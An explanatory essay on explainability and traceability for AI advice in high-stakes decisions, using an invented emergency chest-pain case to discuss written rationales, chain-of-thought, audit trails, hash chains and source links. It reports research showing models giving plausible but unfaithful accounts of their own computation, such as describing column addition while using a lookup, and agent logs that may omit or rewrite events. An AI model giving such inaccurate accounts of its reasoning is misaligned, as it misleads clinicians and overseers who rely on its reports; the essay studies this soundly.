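# Traceability and Explainability in High-Stakes AI Decisions: What Written Rationales Can and Cannot Guarantee

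## An AI decision that comes with written reasons

Explainability is the ability to give a person an understandable account of why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced an output. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records which inputs, system version, settings and people led to that output. Both matter most where an AI system advises someone whose decision can do serious harm, such as a doctor, a lender or an official who grants or refuses benefits. Until a few years ago, specialists usually explained machine-learning models with separate tools. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text, so they can now give reasons for their own recommendations in fluent prose.

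A *rationale* is a text, written by a system or a person, that states the reasons for an output or a decision. A reader may want to know what happened, why the system gave that output, or whether the decision was justified. Each question requires a different kind of evidence. People often confuse these questions, and a well-written rationale makes that easy because it seems to answer all three.

### The chest-pain case

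In this invented case, a 58-year-old arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. The nurse at triage, where staff sort patients by urgency, records the complaint and adds that the patient "seems anxious". The ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, is normal. So is the troponin, a blood test for a protein that injured heart muscle releases. The patient's risk score is low. All of this goes into the hospital's AI assistant, which is built on a language model. The assistant recommends discharge and gives three reasons: the normal ECG, the normal troponin and the low risk score. It does not mention the nurse's remark.

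Every stated reason is true and relevant to whether a patient with chest pain can go home. But nothing on the screen shows whether the remark about anxiety affected the advice. The remark may have had no effect, or the AI might have recommended keeping the same patient for observation without it. The rationale could be identical in both cases.

### How a model writes an answer and its reasons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens as input, computes a next token, appends it, and starts again with the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put this in a formula. Let S₀ be the user's input, let M be the model, and let ⊕ mean "append". Then each cycle is

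S₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The growing sequence is the only thing that carries information from one cycle to the next. The model produces the word "discharge" by this procedure, and it produces the words "because the ECG is normal" by the same procedure. No second component inspects the computation and reports on it.

Under the formula, a token can affect only the tokens that come after it. If the assistant writes its recommendation before its reasons, the written reasons cannot have contributed to the recommendation. Steps written before the recommendation can affect it, because they become part of the input from which the assistant computes it. The formula does not establish whether they did affect it in a given case, or whether the steps omit something else in the input that mattered.

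In an analogy from Levy and colleagues, you are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, and your memory resets completely every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would write whatever you need after the next reset, such as an intermediate result, an abbreviation or a private code. You would not write down every calculation you did in your head, and a visitor who read the board might misunderstand it. Levy and colleagues also describe a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems. The program needs to produce 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to reach 42, but few people would accept that list as an explanation of how it got there. The program could even add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it uses one. It would work just as well, but the list would mislead anyone who took it at face value.

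Levy and colleagues conclude that the text a model writes before its answer is not a faithful explanation of the computation. The whiteboard analogy alone supports only the weaker claim that the text *need not* describe the computation, because a person at the whiteboard could choose to write an honest and fairly full account. We need experiments to find out how often models' texts give such an account.

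### Four kinds of text

The text that reaches a clinician can come from different sources. Some of it is *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras's theorem to get 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Developers build models to work this way mainly because splitting a problem into steps often improves the answer.

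Users of the leading commercial models mostly do not see this text, but they can get a summary of it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who build on Claude models, explains that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and recent Claude models hide it unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and provides a summary on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes its "thought summaries" as condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts. So a hospital that buys an assistant built on one of these models and displays "the model's reasoning" beside each recommendation is displaying one model's summary of another model's text. The summary may be accurate, but the clinician cannot check it because she cannot see the original text.

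A *post hoc explanation* is an account of an output produced afterward, by the same system or by a separate method. Barez and colleagues report an example from work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal activity of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. The model used something like a lookup table for sums of "something near 36" and "something near 60", alongside features that did calculation. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. That method is correct, and so was the sum, but the description left out the lookup. A rationale is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing and *faithful* if it correctly describes the factors that produced the output, and it can have either quality without the other.

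The three reasons in the chest-pain case are probably post hoc, since they appear below the recommendation. But their position is weak evidence, because the screen would look the same whether the assistant worked through the ECG and the troponin at length in a hidden chain of thought and then restated the result, or produced the recommendation at once and found plausible reasons for it afterwards.

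Another case is the *record drafted for a clinician to sign*. Hospitals use language models to write notes and discharge summaries, and in the chest-pain case the assistant might draft a line for the patient's file: "Low-risk chest pain, normal ECG and troponin, discharged home." Once the doctor signs, the line states the doctor's reasons, although the doctor may have read it for only a few seconds. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025), in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, propose a phased plan for bringing such models into hospitals. They place documentation and discharge summaries in the lowest risk class, where "basic traceability" is enough. They place recommendations that a clinician oversees in a high risk class and ask that these come with stepwise reasons and a cross-check against guidelines. The line in the patient's file is hard to classify under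 this plan because it is documentation but also gives the reason for sending someone home with chest pain.

None of these texts resembles the explanations researchers studied before language models. *Feature attribution* gives each input a share in the result. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of a loan refusal in which the applicant's age of 55 contributed 40%. A *heat map* colours the parts of a scan that most influenced a prediction. These methods still dominate in medical imaging. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies, of which 305 relied on post hoc methods alone. Of those 305, 163 used visualisations, 111 used feature relevance and only seven used text. An attribution or a heat map is a measurement made on a model from outside, by a procedure others can rerun. The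 measurement can be bad, but it contains no claims about the patient. A written rationale is more output from a model, and it contains claims about the patient and about medicine, in the form doctors use with one another. A reader can agree with those claims without learning anything about the model.

### What different people want to know

Suppose the clinician discharges the patient. When she makes that decision, she has only minutes to find out whether the three findings are correct, whether the assistant has missed something, and what to do next. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) suggests that emergency staff may care only for information that changes how they act, and that details of a model's workings could get in the way. Its example is a model that uses hair colour as a proxy for some outcome, a detail that may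 be true but doesn't help at the bedside. The triage remark shows the limit of this suggestion, because whether it influenced the advice is also a detail of the model's workings, and a clinician who learned that it had would very likely look at the patient again.

The patient has different questions, such as why they are going home, whether a doctor decided this, and who is responsible if the advice is wrong. Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026), in *Is accuracy enough?*, surveyed 129 patients and 64 staff of Norwegian clinical neurophysiology laboratories, which test nerves, muscles and the brain. Among the patients, 65% worried that staff would rely too much on an AI system's responses, 65% worried that they could not speak with a doctor when they needed to, and 54% worried about who would be responsible when something went wrong. Responsibility was the most common worry among staff, at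 70%. Only 11% of invited patients took part, and nobody there was having a suspected heart attack, so the percentages will not carry over to an emergency department, though the worries probably will. These worries have little to do with how a model works internally, although half of the patients worried that staff would not understand the system well enough.

Suppose the patient comes back two days later with a heart attack. A safety investigator wants to find out what the assistant received, which version was running, what appeared on the screen, who read it and what they did next. The rationale establishes hardly any of this, so she has to turn to the hospital's records. She also wants to know whether the remark about anxiety changed the advice, because if it did, the same thing may be happening to other patients.

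A regulator is less concerned with this patient than with how often the assistant recommends discharge for people who turn out to have heart disease, whether it does worse for women or older people, and whether last year's test results still apply after the supplier's latest update. Mesinovic and colleagues highlight the last problem because suppliers often revise language models, and each revision can change how the system behaves. Counting outcomes would answer the first two questions, but well-written rationales would not answer any of the three, however many the regulator read.

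Finally, a court asks whether the discharge met the legal standard of care and, if not, who is responsible. Górski, who writes about credit scoring, compares a bank that relies on a score to a judge who relies on an expert witness. He observes that Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinions, yet a judge cannot justify a judgment merely by noting that an expert has decided the matter. By the same logic, "the assistant recommended it" would be a weak defence for a hospital. However, Lim and colleagues note that ethics and law both recognise that intense pressure and uncertainty can reduce a person's accountability, and emergency staff work under both.

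### Four terms and their unsettled use

Four words recur in discussions of such a case, and each names something different.

*Transparency* is openness to outsiders about a system's design, data, testing and use. The supplier of the chest-pain assistant would be transparent if it published which model the product runs on, which hospitals supplied the test cases and how many heart attacks the assistant missed. The clinician might still not know why the assistant recommended discharge for this patient.

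*Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can follow directly how a model turns inputs into outputs. In the chest-pain case, if the risk score is a sum of points for age, history and test results, the clinician can add up the points herself and see exactly why the total is low. She cannot trace the output of a large language model such as the assistant in this way, because it depends on billions of numerical parameters. Fotopoulos and colleagues therefore treat interpretability as a passive property, one that a model has because of how it is built.

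They treat *explainability* as an active property: a system, or a method that someone applies to it, generates an account for a particular audience. The assistant's three reasons are an attempt at such an account. Their success depends on whether they are right about the assistant, regardless of whether the ECG reading is accurate.

A *justification* consists of reasons that show a decision to be right or permissible, whether or not they caused it. In the chest-pain case, these reasons are what a normal ECG and a normal troponin together rule out, and which patients the hospital's protocol allows to go home. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes the same distinction. A justification shows why a decision is good, and it need not describe how the decision was made.

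Writers on AI do not keep to these meanings. Lim and colleagues analysed 33 papers on AI in emergency care and found that 29 of them raised transparency, explainability, interpretability or "explicability". Those papers did not clearly distinguish the terms and used them all for the broad concern of whether practitioners and patients can understand well enough how decisions come about. In cancer imaging, "transparent" has been used in nearly opposite senses. Fotopoulos and colleagues found that some researchers called a model transparent because it was a small decision tree that anyone could read, while others used the word for a deep neural network with a heat map attached.

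Specialists in explanation also use the terms inconsistently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, notes that some of them separate interpretability from explainability while others treat the two as synonyms. Miller equates the two, and so do Barez and colleagues. Seven of the 15 people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) considered the terms interchangeable. Mesinovic and colleagues use explainability broadly, to cover transparency, interpretability and the evaluation of a system for bias and fairness. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) originally put explainability at the top of an influential taxonomy by Lipton, who puts interpretability there. A footnote added to the chapter after publication corrects the mistake.

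Loose use of the word "explainable" causes problems when it enters a contract or a rule, though the choice of word may not matter much among writers on emergency care if they share one concern. A hospital that asks for an "explainable" assistant might receive a published description of the model, a points-based score in place of a language model, or a paragraph of prose under each recommendation, and the supplier could claim that any of these meets the request. The paragraph of prose is the cheapest of the three to produce and reveals the least about whether the assistant works.

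### Explaining an output and justifying it

The difference between explanation and justification is the easiest one to miss in the chest-pain rationale. Suppose an engineer reruns the case twenty times, deleting only the triage remark, and the assistant now recommends observation nearly every time. When she restores the remark, it recommends discharge again. She has at least partly explained the original output by showing that the remark tipped it. But she has not justified it, because seeming anxious is no reason to send home a person with chest pain. If anything, she has given the hospital grounds to distrust the advice.

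Suppose instead that nobody ever learns what caused the assistant's output. A cardiologist reviews the file, confirms the ECG and the troponin, recalculates the risk score, finds that the hospital's protocol permits discharge on these findings, and agrees that the patient can be discharged. This justifies the discharge without explaining the assistant's output.

Górski connects this to an older distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone came to a conclusion) and the context of justification (the grounds for the conclusion). A scientist may get a hypothesis from a dream, but colleagues will judge it by the evidence. He remarks that nobody expects a judge to disclose her brain activity or every passing thought, but she must give reasons that rest on the law. People are also unreliable at reporting how they reached their conclusions. *LLMs Should Not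 Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly switched. The paper concludes that a language model that produces plausible rationales deserves credit for producing them, which is a real achievement, but not for explaining a decision.

*The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which examines how courts and public agencies give reasons, treats explanation as part of justification. To justify a decision, one first identifies the main factors behind it and then shows why it was right and just. On this view, the cardiologist's review is incomplete because it does not identify the factors behind the assistant's advice. The disagreement seems smaller once we specify what needs justifying. The cardiologist could determine whether this patient could safely go home without knowing how the assistant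 reached its advice, but that information matters a good deal when judging whether the hospital treated her properly. A patient who learns that the advice depended on a nurse's impression that she was anxious has grounds for complaint even if her heart is healthy.

Even a true explanation of the output would not finish the clinician's work. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that an explanation can be a faithful account of an incorrect output. The paper also argues that even faithful explanations would not supply the justification medicine requires, even if users relied on them exactly as much as they should, because modern clinical judgment does not rest on any single source of information. In the chest-pain case, the clinician also has what the patient tells her, what she finds on examination, and what she knows about who is at home that night. The assistant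 may have received little or none of this information.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also uses "justification" in a wider sense, which concerns the use of a model as a whole, across everyone it affects. Justification in this sense depends on whether the model is reliable, follows the community's rules and relies on legitimate considerations. Ordinary patients lack the statistical training to judge this, so the burden falls on developers and the institutions that use the model. Even if a hospital met that burden fully, with good evidence that the assistant's advice is sound for nearly all patients with chest pain, the advice to send this 58-year-old home could still be wrong.

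## Traceability: what a record of a decision can establish

When the chest-pain patient comes back with a heart attack, the safety investigator has only the records the hospital kept. If it kept only the patient's file, the investigator has one signed line about a normal ECG and troponin, and can answer few of her questions.

*Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) holds that traceability requires more than keeping logs. It requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, and connecting the records of its construction and operation to the goals of governance. Suppose the hospital bought the assistant for patients under 50, but staff gradually began to consult it about everyone. The log would show a 58-year-old's data going in and a recommendation coming out, with nothing amiss. The investigator would need the purchase and approval records to discover that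 staff were using the assistant outside its intended purpose.

### Older meanings of the word

Software engineers defined traceability long before language models existed. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, quotes the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines it as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between items such as requirements, system parts, tests and tasks, especially where one item leads to the next. For example, an engineer might trace a requirement ("warn the user if the troponin result is missing") to the code that implements it, and then to the test that checks the code. Another definition in the same field concerns whether each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing", which is close to Kroll's concern with purpose.

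Laboratories use the word in a stricter sense. JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* calls a measurement result traceable if it can be related to a reference through "a documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which contributes to the measurement uncertainty. Suppose a hospital scale shows 80 kg. A technician calibrated the scale with test weights, a laboratory calibrated those weights against more accurate ones, and so on up to a national standard for the kilogram. Each comparison adds a little uncertainty, and the hospital can use the total to estimate how far off the 80 kg might be.

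A traceable weight has an unbroken chain of calibrations behind it and comes with an estimate of its error. An AI audit trail is also an unbroken chain, but its links only show that one event followed another, and they can't be combined to estimate how wrong a recommendation is likely to be. A recommendation can therefore be fully traceable even if nobody has measured the system's accuracy. The chest-pain assistant needs both traceable measurements and an audit trail, because a faulty troponin result would look like any other number in its input. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026), in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, report the same view from laboratory medicine, where AI systems require traceable measurements as well as documentation of training data, model versions and updates.

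### Records that can stop a release

Azarang distinguishes three levels. *Provenance* concerns where a thing came from. *Traceability* concerns how things relate to one another, such as which test report belongs to which version. *Justifiability* concerns whether the evidence available at the time warranted a release, in which developers move a version of a system from testing into use. It is the only level at which the answer can be no. Justifying a release is different from justifying a decision about a patient.

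Azarang considers a release justifiable if four conditions hold. Suppose the supplier installs a new version of the chest-pain assistant. First, the installed software package must be the one the supplier tested. Second, the whole *system configuration* must match, meaning everything that determines how the system behaves: model version, instructions, tools, retrieval sources and runtime settings. Third, the test results must come from this configuration, not its predecessor. Fourth, someone entitled to do so must have authorised this version for this use, in the right order relative to the evidence. A program can compare the records on each point and block the release if a link is missing.

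Azarang's motivating case shows what happens without such a check. A team's release process, which required a test of the system's behaviour, approved a version based on fourteen evidence records. In all fourteen, the field that should have identified the tested system was empty. The one remaining identifier named a slot in which the software ran, and it was the same for two different releases. None of the team's own checks flagged the problem, but an outside tool did, and the team fixed it within a week.

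The power to refuse is valuable but narrow, because the check covers only whether the records fit together. It would catch a test report for last month's version of the assistant, but not a test that included too few women. Similarly, Azarang concedes that the check can establish that an authorized person approved the release at the right time, but not whether that person gave it any thought.

### What the chest-pain record must hold

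*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) offers the most detailed design for keeping such records. Its *audit trail* is a time-ordered, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the decisions of the people in charge. Small programs called emitters report events such as a training run, a deployment or a change of settings. People enter their approvals, waivers of normal controls and formal statements in the same trail, with reasons and limits. Each entry has the same core fields, including a time, an actor, an event type and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so an auditor can retrieve all the entries for one deployment and put them in order.

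They illustrate the need with an invented assistant, NoteAssist, which drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans for primary care doctors. A hospital committee approves a limited rollout and expects doctors to review every draft. Months later, the patient safety office notices a cluster of late follow-ups on abnormal test results, and in many of these cases the doctor had used NoteAssist. The office wants to know which version was active, which instructions it ran with, when those changed, how often doctors accepted drafts with minimal edits, and who approved the expansion beyond the first users. In many hospitals, these facts are scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and emails. With an audit trail, the office could look up when someone changed the instructions, whether the safeguard for mandatory sections was on, and when anyone last checked the notes for completeness.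 It would still have to review patients' charts to find out whether the drafts caused the delays.

The chest-pain advice calls for a similar record:

| Part of the record | Contents in the chest-pain case |
|---|---|
| Inputs as received | The ECG finding, the troponin value with its unit and normal range, the risk score, the nurse's remark word for word, and any guideline text that the assistant retrieved |
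| System configuration | The model version, the hospital's instructions to the model, its tools and retrieval sources, and settings such as the degree of randomness |
| Output | The recommendation and its three reasons, exactly as they appeared on the screen |
| Human edits | The line that the assistant drafted for the patient's file and the line that the doctor signed |
| Approvals | Who discharged the patient, and who authorised this version for the emergency department and with what limits |
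| Times | When the inputs arrived, the advice appeared, the doctor signed and the patient left |

The words "as received" matter because the patient's file may differ from what the assistant worked on. The laboratory might have corrected the troponin value an hour later, or the software might have cut the nurse's note short. The human edits matter because they are among the few traces of how the doctor used the advice. If she signed the draft unchanged four seconds after it appeared, an investigator would want to ask whether she had thought about it, though this doesn't prove that she hadn't.

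The record also has to make sense to someone who was not there. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes ten questions that a reader should be able to answer from the record of an individual decision. Several are obvious, such as who decided, under which rule and on what material, but others are easy to forget, including what the resulting status does not establish and where someone can challenge it. For example, "low risk" in the patient's file does not establish that her heart is healthy. Automatically checking that a record has the required fields is a weak test. Brandes ran such a check on a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route for challenges were all empty, and the record passed.

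### How a hash chain exposes tampering

An investigator also has to know that nobody has rewritten the log since the heart attack. The usual protection relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. If the data change, the hash changes. In a *hash chain*, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry's content together with the hash of the entry before it:

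hᵢ = H(contentᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

The technique is far older than AI agents, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Ojewale and colleagues use a standard function, SHA-256, for H, but a toy function makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a program turns the content of entry i into a number cᵢ, and the entry's hash hᵢ is the last three digits of 7 × hᵢ₋₁ + cᵢ, starting from h₀ = 0. The chest-pain log has four entries. After the heart attack, someone at the supplier changes entry 2 from "recommends discharge" (c = 275) to "recommends observation" (c = 318).

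| Entry | Original content | c | Original hash | Hash after the change to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, assistant receives inputs | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2 | 14:03, assistant recommends discharge | 275 | 159 | 202 |
| 3 | 14:06, doctor signs the note | 530 | 643 | 944 |
| 4 | 14:20, patient leaves | 164 | 665 | 772 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 7 × 412 + 318 = 3202 for entry 2, so the hash should be 202. The log contains 159, and the change comes to light. If the forger also overwrites 159 with 202, the problem moves to entry 3, where the auditor now computes 944 and finds 643. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute every later hash as well. (The toy function has a further weakness, since a forger could easily invent a different text that also yields 275. With SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to do this.)

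Someone who controls the whole log can easily recompute the later hashes to produce a consistent chain that ends in 772. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes an audit log for biosecurity screening, states that its chain detects accidental damage and tampering by outsiders, but not a rewrite by whoever runs the system. The remedy is to lodge the latest hash with an outside party. If a regulator received the number 665 on the evening of the discharge, they can tell that a log ending in 772 was forged.

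Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If the forger removes entry 4, the remaining three entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but it can rule out truncation only if the auditor has the final hash or the number of entries from another source. To allow for this, they suggest that organisations anchor the log to an external time-stamping service.

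Many systems lack even basic protection against tampering. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs from level 0 to level 3. At level 0, anyone can change an entry unnoticed. Append-only and hash-chained logs fall in between, and at level 3, digital signatures let outsiders verify the entries. Only two of the approaches the paper surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

### Entries that were false from the start

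Suppose instead that the assistant received the nurse's remark, but the logging program left it out of entry 1, so that c = 388 instead of 412. The hashes are then 388, 991, 467 and 433. The auditor recomputes them and they all match, and the regulator's copy of the final hash is also 433. The investigator has strong evidence that nobody changed the log, but wrongly concludes from it that the assistant never saw the remark.

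A better hash function would not help, because a hash chain protects an entry only after someone writes it. Brandes calls the missing property *fidelity*, the truth of what the record contains about the decision. A procedure that reads only the record cannot distinguish a true record from a false one of the same form. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) makes a related distinction between a log's integrity and its completeness. No field in a log can reveal an event that nobody logged. EU law will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but Zhao points out that the rule does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

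The investigator needs a second record from a different source. *Hearsay* (2026) describes a way to do this for AI agents, which consist of a language model and a surrounding program that calls it. A separate process, outside that program's control, keeps a ledger of every request to the model and every reply. Comparing the ledger with the program's own record shows what the program omitted, invented or rewrote. At the hospital, the triage system could keep its own log of what it sent to the assistant. The investigator would then find the nurse's remark in the triage log but not in the assistant's, and know that one of the logs was wrong. If the same supplier wrote both logs, agreement between them would be much weaker evidence that they were accurate.

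### Version labels and content-based identifiers

Even an honestly kept log can fail to identify the system that gave the advice. Suppose entry 2 lists the system as "Assistant 4.2". This label identifies the system only as long as everyone changes the label whenever they change the system. If an engineer edits the hospital's instructions to the model but keeps the label, two different systems share a name. A *content-based identifier* avoids this problem because a program computes it as a hash of the configuration, so changing even one word of the instructions changes the identifier.

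NIST's *GMP 13* (2019), a laboratory guide from the US standards institute, states that a test number issued by NIST does not prove that a measurement is traceable. The number shows that a document exists somewhere, but traceability also requires the chain of calibrations.

Azarang surveyed what software platforms record on this point, using the public documentation of 47 platforms. Developers use 20 of them to build and release software of any kind, and the other 27 serve AI models or agents, including platforms from Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. AI sessions graded each platform "default", "opt-in" or "absent" on four items: a hash of the released file, a record of who approved the release and when, a record of where the product came from, and a content-based identifier of the whole configuration. They assigned all 188 grades twice, the second time without access to the first results.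 Azarang also saved a hash of each page consulted, so that anyone who repeats the survey can tell whether the page has changed.

None of the 47 platforms was found to record a content-based identifier of the whole configuration by default, though two offered a partial form of this as an option. Of the 27 AI platforms, 16 recorded the configuration, or most of it, as a numbered version, but these numbers may not fully identify what ran. On Google's Vertex AI, a numbered revision of an agent never changes, but it contains the addresses of stored files rather than the files themselves. On Vercel, a routing rule can change which model answers while the deployment keeps its identity. Azarang also cites a study of the largest public collection of AI models, in which about 41% of changes to model weights left no trace in the name or the documentation.

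The result is fairly robust for a survey of documentation. The two rounds of grading gave the same answer to this question for all 20 general platforms and for 23 of the 27 AI platforms. The first-round grade for the other four was "default", which would have refuted the main finding. Azarang settled all four on the stricter reading. The round done without access to earlier grades produced no "default" grades. But the survey covers only what vendors describe, and a vendor may keep such identifiers internally without mentioning them. The finding may also become outdated quickly, and Azarang plans to repeat the survey by February 2027.

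A hospital could solve part of the problem by hashing its own instructions, tool definitions and guideline library, but it cannot hash a model that runs on a supplier's servers. *Silent Updates*, a study Azarang cites, looked at nine model providers and seven hosting companies and found none that published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in use was the one in the documentation. Comparing a single hash of the whole test system with one of the live system would also raise an alarm at every release, because the two are supposed to differ in some respects, such as the name of the environment. Azarang proposes declaring beforehand which parts must match and which may differ.

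### Four cases that test the concept

Suppose the hospital logs everything in the table of contents above, chains the entries, and lodges the hashes with a regulator. The assistant's advice is then fully traceable but still unexplained, because nobody can follow its large language model from input to output. The investigator can establish that the input included the remark about anxiety and that the output was "discharge", but not whether the remark affected the output. Ojewale and colleagues accept that an audit trail shows the order of events without showing that one caused another. The log does help with finding the cause, though, because an engineer can use it to rerun the exact case without the remark.

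Suppose the hospital had used a points score that any nurse can add up instead of the assistant, and nobody recorded which version of the score was in use. A total of three or less counts as low risk. In the spring, the hospital cut the points for being over 55 from two to one. The patient is over 55 and has two points from other items, so the old version gives 4 and the new version gives 3. The file contains only the words "low risk". Because the score is simple, the investigator can work out that the new version fits the result and the old one does not. But this works only if someone kept both versions and the patient's other items, and if nobody made a mistake in the addition that night. The score's use on this patient is therefore only weakly traceable, even though the score is about as interpretable as a model can be.

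An open model without a log is less traceable. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the code that the social network X published for its recommender, the system that chooses which posts a user sees. They worked backwards from the finished timeline through some 615,000 lines of code and found 13 dead ends, where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. One line multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75 unless X has set another value, and the published code does not show whether it has. Even with every gap filled, the code would not show why a particular post appeared last Tuesday, because that also depends on what the system received at that moment. Likewise, if the hospital ran a model that anyone can download but kept no log, nobody could reconstruct the advice by studying the model.

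Finally, suppose the log contains the assistant's three reasons in fluent prose, with a time and a valid hash. The investigator can establish that this text appeared on the doctor's screen at 14:03 and that nobody has edited it since. She cannot establish from the log that the ECG, the troponin and the risk score produced the recommendation. *Hearsay* makes the same point about its own ledger, much of which is the agent's own words. An entry shows that the agent produced those words, but not that they are true. *The Khipu Problem* (2026) warns that a system can also display a persuasive rationale while obscuring which approval made the action permissible.

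Records of human approval have a similar weakness. In a constructed example from Zhao, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's log records that a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window. The firm's policy requires a permission that a person has approved beforehand, but the server that issues those permissions has no record of one. The log entry therefore shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under that user's account. Similarly, a click on "accept" under the doctor's name does not establish that she read the three reasons or agreed with them.

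### Re-running a logged decision

Even with a complete log, the engineer often cannot reproduce the advice by putting the same inputs into the same configuration. At typical settings a language model chooses each token partly at random, so one run may end in "discharge" and the next in "keep for observation". The supplier may have updated the model since, and Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad note that small changes in the wording of the instructions can also alter the response. If the supplier has withdrawn that version of the model, the engineer cannot re-run it. The guideline library may have changed too, unless someone kept the old one.

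A re-run can still be informative. Suppose the engineer runs the logged case twenty times and gets "discharge" fourteen times and "observation" six times. She has learned that the advice depended partly on chance, even though she has not reproduced the original event. The hospital would probably want to know this before using the system for another patient. If all twenty runs give "discharge", the log is consistent with the system's behaviour. That does not confirm that the log is accurate, because a log that omitted the nurse's remark might produce the same result.

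Under Brandes's sensible rule, a decision record should indicate whether someone can derive the decision again and, if not, which elements prevent this. Admitting that a step involved judgment is acceptable, because readers are better off knowing this than wrongly believing that a computation settled the matter. In the chest-pain case, the record would list the random element in the model and the doctor's own assessment of the patient, which nobody can repeat.

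### What logging costs in privacy

A record that can answer the investigator's questions contains a great deal about the patient. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that logs minimise personal content, prefer data about an event to its full text, and redact what remains. Their demonstration software follows this advice by storing hashes of requests and responses, with an optional short preview. But a hash of the triage note would only let the investigator check a copy of the note that someone kept elsewhere. If nobody kept one, she could not recover the words "seems anxious", and the question about the remark would have no answer. (She could guess the wording and compare hashes. So could anyone else with access to the log, so a hash protects short and predictable text poorly.)

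A reasonable compromise is to keep hashes and summaries in the audit trail and the full text in a separate store with tighter access, as Ojewale and colleagues also describe. The hospital can then delete the text after a fixed period without breaking the chain. Afterward, the chain still proves that a note existed and that nobody replaced its hash. Removing names from the text gives patients only limited privacy protection. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad note that laboratory data may still identify a patient when combined with demographic or clinical details.

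Logs also record what staff do. A record of how many seconds a doctor spent on each draft would help the investigator, but it would also help a manager who wanted to rank doctors by speed. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people from many industries who work with algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 considered the changes positive. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and most had five years' experience or less, so the figures may not apply to hospitals. Still, a doctor who knows she is being timed can leave each draft open longer before she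 signs it.

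## Tracing a statement to its source

A log can prove that the assistant's three reasons appeared on the doctor's screen, but the doctor also needs to know whether they are true. Liu, Chen and Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, propose that developers of medical AI help her by linking a system's output to its sources. For a model that predicts a risk, they would show feature attributions, as their hospital in Taiwan does with a system that warns of low blood pressure during dialysis. For a system that generates text, they argue that explainability often works better as "traceability and verifiability". Each generated statement should link, where feasible, to a chart entry, a guideline or another retrieved document, with a timestamp. Readers should be able to tell retrieved text from text the model composed. If the system lacks enough information, it should refuse to answer or ask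 a person to supply the rest, because a persuasive narrative can seem clinically coherent even when it rests on incomplete facts.

Liu and colleagues offer this as a perspective and state that nobody has validated it. They illustrate the requirements with an assistant that has supported doctors on dialysis rounds since April 2024, but they do not claim that it meets all of them.

The proposal expands "explainability" to include tracing a statement to its source. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* does the same, but Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, treat traceability and explainability as separate. The change has practical appeal because any doctor can open a laboratory result. But a source link shows what supports a statement, not why the system produced it, so it doesn't explain why the assistant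 recommended discharge.

### Four questions about one sentence

Suppose the assistant expands one of its reasons into a sentence with two links: "The troponin is normal [laboratory result, 13:40], which makes a heart attack unlikely [chest-pain guideline, section 4]." The clinician can ask four things about it:

1. Do the sources exist?
2. Do they say this?
3. Are they sufficient for the conclusion?
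4. Did the assistant use them, or find them afterwards?

Peng and Feng ask the first three questions about health answers in general. They add that citations, as ordinarily displayed, often let readers check only whether a source exists, and sometimes not even that.

In the chest-pain case, a program could easily check that the cited sources exist. It would need to confirm that the laboratory system holds a troponin result for this patient at 13:40 and that the hospital's guideline has a section 4.

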